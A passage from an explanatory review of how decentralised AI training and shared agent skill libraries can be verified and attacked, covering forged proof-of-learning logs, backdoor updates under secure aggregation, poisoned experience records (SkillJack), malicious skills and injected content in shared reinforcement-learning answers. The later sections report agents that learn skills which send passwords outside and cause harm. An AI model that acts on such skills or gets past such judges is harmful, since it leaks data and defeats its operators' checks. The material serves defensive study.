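3. The verifier checks that the run started from an acceptable model.
4. It picks some of the saved points and repeats the *k* steps that follow each one, using the logged data and settings.
5. It accepts the log if every result is within a distance δ of the next saved point.

When hospital A trained for two steps, its parameter went from 1 to 1.8 to 2.28. A verifier with A's records can repeat the second step from 1.8 and check whether the result is 2.28. The third step of the protocol is easy in a pool that trains together, because everyone starts from the same known model. In other settings, a thief could train a stolen model for a few steps and claim that the stolen model was a lucky starting point.

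The logs can be very large. If a participant in the Covenant run had saved its parameters after every 10 of the 30 steps in a round, the log for that round would have taken up about 870 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for its compressed update. To repeat one of the three 10-step stretches, the verifier would have needed a third of the computation the participant used.

The verifier also has to see the data it checks. If the participant goes through its records ten times and the verifier repeats a random tenth of each pass, the verifier can expect to see this share of the records:

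$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Hospitals that joined a pool to avoid showing anyone their records would hardly accept that.

Jia and colleagues have the verifier check the largest changes in each pass through the data, because honest training steps tend to be small and a forger who takes a shortcut may produce an unusually large one. Checking random stretches of training works well against a participant who fakes many of them to save work, but poorly against a saboteur who fakes only a few. If a participant fakes half of 100 stretches and the verifier repeats five at random, the verifier has a 97% chance of catching at least one fake. If the participant fakes only one stretch, the chance is 5%.

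### Forged logs and inexact hardware

The verifier needs the tolerance δ because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. Real processors keep more digits, but they may add in different orders, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times.

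A tolerance also lets false values through. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces many differences to one number, so several different checkpoints can pass the same check.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that forging a training log can take less work than training the model, contrary to what Jia and colleagues had argued earlier. The 2022 team included several of the original researchers. They found that an earlier attack worked only under generous settings, such as 100 steps between saved points and a 10% tolerance, and failed when both were made about ten times smaller. Their own forgeries passed under many different settings and took a fraction of the computation. They trace the weakness partly to the tolerance and partly to checking only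 some of the updates, since a forger who knows the selection rule can influence which ones the verifier checks. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training behaves. In any pool that pays for work, a participant could therefore copy someone else's model and invent a training history for it.

If both computers produced exactly the same numbers, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. One way to make them match is to calculate with extra digits and then round. Results of 2.28004 and 2.28001 both become 2.280. Two results on either side of a rounding boundary would still round to different numbers, so the participant has to record which way it rounded in such cases.

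*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions work from 2024 that made training deterministic enough to replay. In an "optimistic" scheme of this kind, the pool accepts an update by default, and an auditor repeats the training only if somebody challenges the update. The auditor still needs access to the data and parameters, and enough computing power for whatever training it repeats.

### Proving a training step without showing the data

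A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Hospital A could use one to prove that it knows a record (*x*, *y*) that matches its commitment and satisfies

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.05 \times 2x(wx - y)$$

for *w* = 1 and *w*_new = 1.8. The verifier learns neither *x* nor *y* from the proof, though the update itself can still leak information about them.

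Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. Many systems rely on a method called sumcheck. For example, suppose A has committed to the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 7 and claims that they add up to 16. These numbers are the values of *g*(*a*, *b*) = 2 + 2*a* + *b* + 2*ab* when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1.

1. A adds up *g* over both values of *b* and sends the result, 5 + 6*a*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 16.
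2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 10, which gives 65.
3. A sends *g*(10, *b*), which is 22 + 21*b*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again and confirms that 22 and 43 add up to 65.
4. The verifier picks a random *b*, say 3, which gives 85. A then proves from its commitment that *g*(10, 3) is 85.

If A had claimed a total of 17, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so with a random *a* from an enormous range, A would almost certainly have another false claim to defend, which the last step would expose. Checking the total of four numbers takes two rounds, and checking the total of a million takes about 20. Random masks stop the lines from revealing the numbers. This method suits most of a neural network's work, which consists of multiplying and adding, and public lookup tables handle the other operations.

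*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used these tools to prove a complete step of adapter training, including the model's answer, the gradients and the new parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a single training example, the proof took 249 seconds and the commitments another 554. Proving 30 steps, as many as in one Covenant round, would take about 6.7 hours on one processor if none of the commitment work could be reused. Covenant's participants trained a model more than five times as large, updated all of its parameters and used many examples per step. Proving an update to every parameter is harder than proving an adapter update. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image network with 10 million parameters.

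### Tying the proof to a dataset

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system that covers a whole training run and ties it to a fixed set of data:

1. The participant calculates a code from each record together with its source, licence and topic. It combines the codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one code is left. It publishes this code, along with its settings and a code for the starting model.
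2. For each batch, it proves that the records belong to the committed set. It can do this without revealing which records it chose.
3. It proves that each training step followed the published settings, and that it started where the previous step ended.
4. It merges the proofs for all the steps into one short proof that anyone can check.

The proof can also enforce quotas. In one test, medical records could make up no more than 5% of each pass, and an auditor could confirm this without reading any of the records. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed. The simplified arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

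Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. Even at the lower figure, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. These times are hard to compare with Liao and colleagues' results because Akgül and colleagues don't name the language model they used or give its size. They also cite Fang and colleagues' paper under the wrong title. These are reasons to wait for someone else to reproduce the figures.

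The quotas depend on labels that the participant or its data supplier attached. If a participant labels medical records as general text, the proof will still confirm that it kept to the 5% limit. Someone trustworthy must therefore check the labels before the proof can support a claim that the data were sound.

### Proving how a finished model performs

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving each training step by proving only how well the finished model does on a test:

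1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss on ordinary text, and what range of results to accept.
2. The participant commits to its model's parameters.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text.
4. The participant runs the model on the text and proves that the committed parameters give the loss it reports.

The order stops the participant from tuning its model to the test. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds. They got these figures by timing the separate operations on made-up numbers and adding the times, with some values interpolated. They don't report timing a complete proof on a real model.

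The estimates are for 512 tokens, a few hundred words. At 41 seconds per 512 tokens, a test on a million tokens would take about 22 hours, unless longer tests take less time per token. Committing to the parameters takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so a model the size of Covenant-72B would need at least about two and a half hours. The participant would have to make a new commitment for every version of the model, but could reuse it for several tests of that version.

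A pool that can see the updates can measure the loss for itself, as Gauntlet does, so a proof of the loss is useful mainly when the participant keeps its parameters secret. The proof doesn't show how those parameters were produced. A stolen model would pass, and so would a model with a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the auditor's text.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the software

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory called an enclave. The processor calculates a code from the program as it loads and signs that code with a key built into the chip. A verifier checks the signature and compares the code with that of the approved program. This process, called attestation, needs no mathematical proof of the computation, so it adds little computing overhead.

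Akgül and colleagues used an enclave for the part of their system that selects the data and fixes the settings. This added 3% to 6% to the running time. The gradients were calculated outside the enclave, so the signature alone did not show that the participant had calculated them correctly. An enclave that did all the training could attest to more of the process, but it would still accept whatever records its owner supplied.

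Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. In an open pool, a participant with a motive to cheat owns the machine and can take it apart. A participant that extracted the chip's key could sign any statement.

### What the proofs establish and cost

| Method | Stated computation | Committed data | Sound data | Safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs with a tolerance | Partly, but participants can forge them | Only for the batches checked | No | No |
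| Exact re-execution | Yes, for the steps repeated | Yes, for the steps repeated | Only if the auditor also examines the data | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No, but it can show that labels meet quotas | No |
| Proof of a finished model's loss | No, only the test | No | No | Only as far as the test measures it |
| Secure hardware | Yes, for what runs inside it | Only if the approved program checks the data | No | No |

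The next table shows the resources each method requires. The times for zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT each come from one processor of the same type, but with different amounts of memory.

| Method | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify | What others must trust | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and re-execution | Any that the verifier can run | Ordinary training, plus storage | The time to repeat the chosen steps | A verifier who sees the data, and any tolerance | Formulas |
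| zkLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters, one step, one example | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 1.9–3.7 s | The cryptography and the software | Measured by its developers |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Unnamed | 16.8–31.2 s per step | About 0.18 s for the whole run | The same, and the data labels | Reported by its developers |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s for commitments | Under 0.5 s | The same, and the auditor's choice of test | Estimated from timings of separate operations |
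| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 s, plus about half an hour for commitments | Under 0.5 s | The same | Estimated, partly by interpolation |
| Secure hardware | Unnamed | 3–6% extra running time | Not reported | The chip's maker and the approved program | Reported for data selection and settings only |

### Checking updates that nobody may see

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server, which makes the earlier defences hard to apply. In a common design, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send 0.8, 0.4 and 11.6, where the last is the result of the typing error. A and B agree on 3, A and C on 4, and B and C on 6.

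| Hospital | True update | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 + 3 + 4 = 7.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 − 3 + 6 = 3.4 |
| C | 11.6 | 11.6 − 4 − 6 = 1.6 |
| Total | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The secret numbers cancel in the total, so the server gets the right mean, about 4.27. But C's message is now the smallest of the three. The server can't take a median or compare one update with another. It could test whether the total makes the model worse, but the test wouldn't show whose update to leave out.

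Participants can partly solve this by proving that their hidden updates are no longer than a set limit. Each participant sends a commitment to its update, the masked update, and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed update is within the limit and is the same one that was masked. The server leaves out anyone without a valid proof, and the remaining participants help it cancel the excluded participant's masks. With a limit of 1, A and B can prove that their updates are short enough and C cannot, so the server gets a total of 1.2 and a mean of 0.6. But with only two hospitals left, each can subtract its own update from the total and learn the other's.

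A limit on an update's length does not restrict its direction, so C passes if it shortens its update to 1. In the hospital model with a backdoor parameter *v*, one dishonest participant out of four could send −1 for *v* in every round, moving the average by −0.25 each time. After 20 rounds, *v* would reach −5, and the participant would have given a valid proof in every round. The limit can also force an honest hospital with unusual patients to shorten its update. Limits are more useful in large pools with few bad participants, like those Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated.

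A pool could require a stricter proof, for instance that each hidden update is close to the previous round's average. This would restrict what saboteurs could submit, but it would also restrict honest participants whose updates differ from that average.

The pool can instead divide its members into small groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and take the median of the group averages. This has the same drawback as bucketing, and it also hides each participant's update among fewer others. Alternatively, the server can unmask the updates inside an enclave and apply a robust rule there, as long as the participants trust the chip.

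In principle, a participant could also prove that its hidden update came from the agreed training step on committed data. This would combine secure aggregation with a proof like Liao and colleagues', and each participant would have to do the extra computation for a proof in every round.

### Honest work on chosen data

Suppose hospital A's 2 cm cases took between 5 and 7 hours, with an average of 6, while B's took 4. If both use all their records, the shared model predicts 5 hours. But A loses more from overruns than from idle theatres, so it commits only to the cases that took 7 hours. The shared model now predicts 5.5 hours, which suits A better but raises B's error from 1 hour to 1.5. Every record is real and A's calculations are correct, so A can still prove that it ran the agreed computation on the committed data.

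An outside registry that recorded each operation as it happened could expose the missing cases. A would then have to use all its records, but its patients would still differ from B's. A could also openly choose a loss that penalises overruns more heavily, and a proof would confirm that it had used that loss.

B could ask A to prove that its update does not raise the loss on B's own cases. When *w* is below 2, a small increase helps both hospitals, so A could provide that proof. When *w* is between 2 and 3, any change that moves the model toward what A wants moves it away from what B wants.

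## What changes when agents share written skills and experience instead of weights?

Hospitals A and B have to compromise on *w* because averaging leaves them with a single model. Participants who share written skills can each keep their own version. A bank that receives a skill for verifying business customers can read it and change one step without changing anyone's model parameters. But an agent that loads the skill follows it with whatever access its owner has granted, so a stranger's instructions can make it open customer files and send messages if it has permission to do so.

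### A library that agents update overnight

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system that pools skills among users of OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. Its cycle takes a day:

1. Users give their agents tasks as usual. The system records each session, including the agent's actions, the results from its tools and its final answer.
2. It groups the sessions by the skills the agents loaded. If a skill worked for some users and failed for others, comparing their sessions can show when it fails.
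3. A language model called the evolver reads the successes and failures together. It can edit the skill, write a new one or change nothing.
4. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, using idle users' machines. It accepts the new version only if a model judges that it did better.
5. All the agents receive the updated library for the next day.

Ma and colleagues tested this in a six-day simulated deployment with eight users. The language model Qwen3-Max did all the work, including the validation. The tasks came from a 60-task benchmark with six categories, and the results cover four of those categories.

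| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose | What changed in the library the night before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | Day 2 | A rewritten skill for summarising messages |
| Search | 22.7% | 34.6% | Days 2 and 4 | A skill for checking that files exist, then nothing |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | Day 2 | A skill for checking folders and input files |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% | Day 5 | Nothing |

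The last column weakens the result. All of the gain in safety and more than a third of the gain in search came after nights when the library did not change and the validator got a higher score by retesting the same skills. Ma and colleagues credit the gain in search to a series of updates, but chance seems a more likely explanation for the second rise. That possibility also casts doubt on their claim that the library cannot get worse, since a validator that keeps whatever scores higher will sometimes keep a change that scored higher by chance.

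The test had no comparison group of users whose agents learned alone, so it does not show how much sharing contributed. Ma and colleagues call the test small-scale.

In a separate test of three requests, one round of rewriting raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as where to put the file. The score for working out deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Written skills may therefore be more useful for passing on facts about tools and procedures than for improving judgement.

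### Passing experience to a different model

*OpenKAGE* tests sharing among agents that play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. Three agents play in separate copies of the same world. Each keeps private notes on where it has been and what it owns, and shares general lessons, along with skills written as short programs. A language model merges and rewords the lessons every two game days, but only a program's author can revise it. Each program carries its author's name and its record of successes and failures.

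Each row of the table covers 30 agents, in ten runs of three agents each. Players need obsidian to build a portal to the Nether, a more dangerous region.

| Condition | Deaths per agent | Made diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Reached the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Lessons shared without merging | 17.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| No sharing | 17.4 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| No lasting memory or skills | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

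Most of the fall in deaths came from giving agents their own memory and skills, since agents that shared nothing died almost as rarely as those in the full system. Sharing may have helped more with the hardest goals, but six agents against two is weak evidence. Sharing lessons without merging them looks worse than not sharing, perhaps because agents had to read many similar incidents instead of one clear rule. With each of the four language models tested, 62% to 65% of skill calls ran a program that another agent had written.

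The researchers then gave the lessons and programs from a group running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to a new group running on GLM-5.3-Flash. Parameters can't be averaged across models with different designs, but both models can read the same text. Over three runs, the new agents died an average of 19.7 times each, compared with 25.7 for agents that started with nothing. Seven of the nine new agents found diamonds, compared with three of the nine that started with nothing.

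This is evidence of transfer to another model but not to another setting, because every group played in the same world. *OpenKAGE* acknowledges that its evidence comes from one game and one world, mostly over 30 game days. It also acknowledges that ten runs per condition are too few to tell which component the results depend on.

### Honest skills that do harm

Skills can also make an agent worse even when every contributor is honest. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, had 11 models write skills from tasks they had attempted and reuse those skills on later tasks. When each skill covered a whole task, average success fell by 1.2 percentage points for skills written as text and 4.1 for skills written as code. When the agents divided their tasks into subtasks and wrote a skill for each, average success rose by 1.9 points for text and 0.5 for code.

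These averages hide large differences between models. On one benchmark, whole-task text skills raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B from 7.4% to 18.0% but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 27.3% to 17.0%. Each agent reused only its own skills, and another owner's skills could fit even less well. Feng and colleagues propose a score that a pool could calculate without running anything. It is the product of how closely a skill matches real tasks and how evenly its relevance is spread across them.

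No such score can settle a conflict of objectives. Suppose banks A and B share a library, and the evolver removes a second identity check from the verification skill. The share of applications that Bank A's agents complete successfully rises from 70% to 80%, but Bank B's falls from 90% to 70% because it has to meet stricter rules. If the validator tests 100 cases from A and 20 from B, overall success rises from 73% to 78%, and both banks get the new version. Bank B can read the change and restore the check in its own copy, but only if someone there notices, and the next automatic update could remove it again.

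### Skills in public repositories

Developers also publish skills on GitHub. For *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 84,200 skills from 7,776 repositories, along with 750,898 changes to them, up to April 2026. Nearly all the skills described a workflow, but only 35.2% included a step for checking the result and 49.6% explained what to do if something failed. Only 14.6% contained scripts, so a scanner that looked just for malicious programs would miss most of what these skills could make an agent do.

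Huang and colleagues also ran two security scanners on 876 changes that developers had made to improve security. One scanner gave fewer serious warnings after 15.2% of the changes and more after 12.5%. The other gave fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. For the rest, the number of serious warnings stayed the same. These results suggest that a receiver shouldn't trust an update just because its description mentions security. They don't prove that most of the changes failed, because scanners can miss real improvements.

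Some published skills are malicious. Huang and colleagues cite a study that documented hidden instructions in real skill collections and collected skills whose behaviour confirmed they were malicious.

### Libraries that become unsafe through use

An agent can also write an unsafe skill itself. Suppose a user asks for a script that copies a project's settings, including its passwords, to an outside address, and asks the agent to save this as the standard setup. Later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent follows the saved skill. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, call this skill misevolution and built a test for it, SkillMisEvo-Gym:

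1. An agent gets three tasks that contain harmful requests, then updates its skill library.
2. It gets three related harmless tasks and updates the library again.
3. It repeats both steps twice, which makes 18 tasks.
4. The test erases everything except the library and gives the agent three harmless tasks in a new session.

The researchers wrote 25 such sequences, with 525 tasks in all, and tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, loaded them in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. When harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In the two combinations where the researchers varied the number of harmful tasks, three raised the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%.

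Learning skills made agents better at the harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more likely to complete the harmful requests in 17. A validator that checks only task success could therefore approve an unsafe skill. SkillClaw's validator checks success and stability, yet SkillClaw was one of the safer methods in this test. With the OpenClaw agent, an independent AI judge found no harm in the new session. But the agent completed only 17% of the harmless tasks there, compared with 24% when it learned nothing, so it may have been safe partly because it learned little of use. The test also gave each agent its own library, so SkillClaw could not compare sessions from different users.

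Mao and colleagues propose a defence, SafeEvolve, that checks skills twice. When an agent writes a skill, one model marks unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them without adding text. When an agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and retires skills that keep appearing in harmful sessions. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of harmless tasks. The table gives averages for the OpenClaw agent with two learning methods.

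| Defence | New-session tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks that caused harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| The same controls, guided only by usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm the most, but it also removed steps that later tasks needed. Selecting skills for usefulness alone produced the most capable agents but led to twice as much harm as SafeEvolve. Participants with different objectives could reasonably disagree about which method to choose.

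### Poisoned experience that outlasts its source

An attacker may not need access to the skill library. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considered an attacker who can only add false records to the experience an agent learns from, which the agent's own software then turns into skills. The study gave the same 150 records to two systems that build skills this way, SkillX and Anything2Skill. Of these records, 65 made a harmful action look like ordinary work, 65 described similar actions openly, and 20 were clean.

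An AI judge flagged 98.5% of the disguised records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. With Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. The drop was partly due to innocent-sounding names and descriptions. In a sample of SkillX's skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10.0% when it also saw the name and description. Reviewers should therefore check a skill's content before reading its name and description.

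Deleting the false records did not undo the damage. In a test with 25 tasks, SkillX selected a skill that broke the rules in 40% of them before Ying and colleagues deleted the records and in 32% afterward. In another test, it selected such skills for 56.2% of the tasks the attacker targeted and 20.0% of unrelated ones. But 305 of the 356 skills in that library came from poisoned records, so these rates are weak evidence about a large library with a few bad skills. They also used only one language model, and counted a skill as harmful if their detectors flagged it, without running it on live services.

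In a small trial, monitoring what agents do worked better than reviewing the skills. A monitor with fixed rules stopped every violation in 15 tasks with SkillX. With Anything2Skill, the same rules left violations in 85% of tasks, because its skills worded the actions differently. Adding rules to cover those failures lowered that to 20%.

### Shared answers that retrain other models

Text can also change weights if participants train on it. One method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's reward, *r*, with the others':

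$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average reward for that question and σ is the standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, μ and σ are both 0.5. The correct answers get *A* = 1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training then makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely.

In the decentralised version, participants exchange answers and each trains its own model on all the answers. The reward usually depends only on the format and the final result. If a correct answer contains an unwanted sentence, the other models learn that sentence along with the solution.

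Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with small language models, one dishonest participant and three honest ones. Within 20 rounds, the unwanted content could appear in more than 60% of the honest models' answers. The researchers tried four kinds of content and two defences:

| What the dishonest participant's answers contained | Effect on honest models without a defence | Likelihood check | AI judge |
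|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Code that loads an outsider's software | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum | In about 90% of answers | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after about 50 rounds |
| Correct but needlessly long reasoning | More than doubled the length of answers | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

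For the likelihood check, each participant runs incoming answers through its own copy of the model and rejects any answer with a token that isn't among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This requires everyone to have the same model. The check let the false sum through, probably because the model already gave the wrong number a fairly high probability.

The AI judge also works when participants have different models. It reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds something malicious. In a separate test, it accepted fewer than 4% of the answers with a false sum or an irrelevant phrase, but it rejected a quarter of good, honest solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of the honest solutions but missed the irrelevant phrase 37% of the time. Neither defence was tested against an attacker who had adapted to it.

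The long answers are hard to stop because they are correct. They would be a problem for a participant that pays for every token, though perhaps not for one with plenty of computing power. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit, which a pool would have to set for each kind of task. Participants could also check one another's answers by regenerating them, if they all have the same model and can reproduce its calculations exactly. If the pool assigns the random numbers used to generate answers, this check could also stop someone from generating many answers and submitting the longest.

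### Inspection, provenance, removal and blame

| | Written skills and experience | Updates and merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read every line, though a harmful step may look ordinary | Tests show behaviour only on the inputs tried |
| Provenance | The pool can store the author and sources of each skill | The server may know who sent an update, but averaging mixes it with the others |
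| Removal | The pool can delete a skill and anything derived from it | Usually requires retraining, unless contributions stay in separate parts |
| Blame | Logs can show which skills an agent loaded before it did harm | It is hard to trace a behaviour to one contribution |

Written skills do better on every row, but a pool can lose these advantages. Each merge or rewrite makes provenance harder to keep. *OpenKAGE* keeps a record of each program's author, but it deletes the agents' own copies of their lessons after merging them, so undoing a bad merge would require separate logs. It also records when several agents confirm a lesson, but one owner with several accounts could fake that confirmation.

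Ying and colleagues recommend linking every skill to the records behind it, so that deleting a record triggers a review of the skills it produced. If a skill came from 50 sessions and one was false, the pool could withdraw the skill and rebuild it from the other 49, as long as it had kept them. Withdrawing the skill would not recall files an agent had already sent to an outsider. It also would not repair a model that had trained on the text, because any backdoor or hidden trait the model had picked up would be in its weights.

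When an agent loads several skills at once, it is harder to tell which one caused harm. If a task results in harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent had loaded. If one of five skills is unsafe, the other four are also blamed, but over many tasks the unsafe one should be blamed most often. Without this step, the rate of harm on benign tasks during learning rose from 4.4% to 8.2%.

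Even when the records identify the skill, it may be unclear who is responsible. In a system like SkillClaw, one user's session may supply the unsafe step, the evolver may write it into a skill, the validator may approve it, and another user's agent may carry it out.
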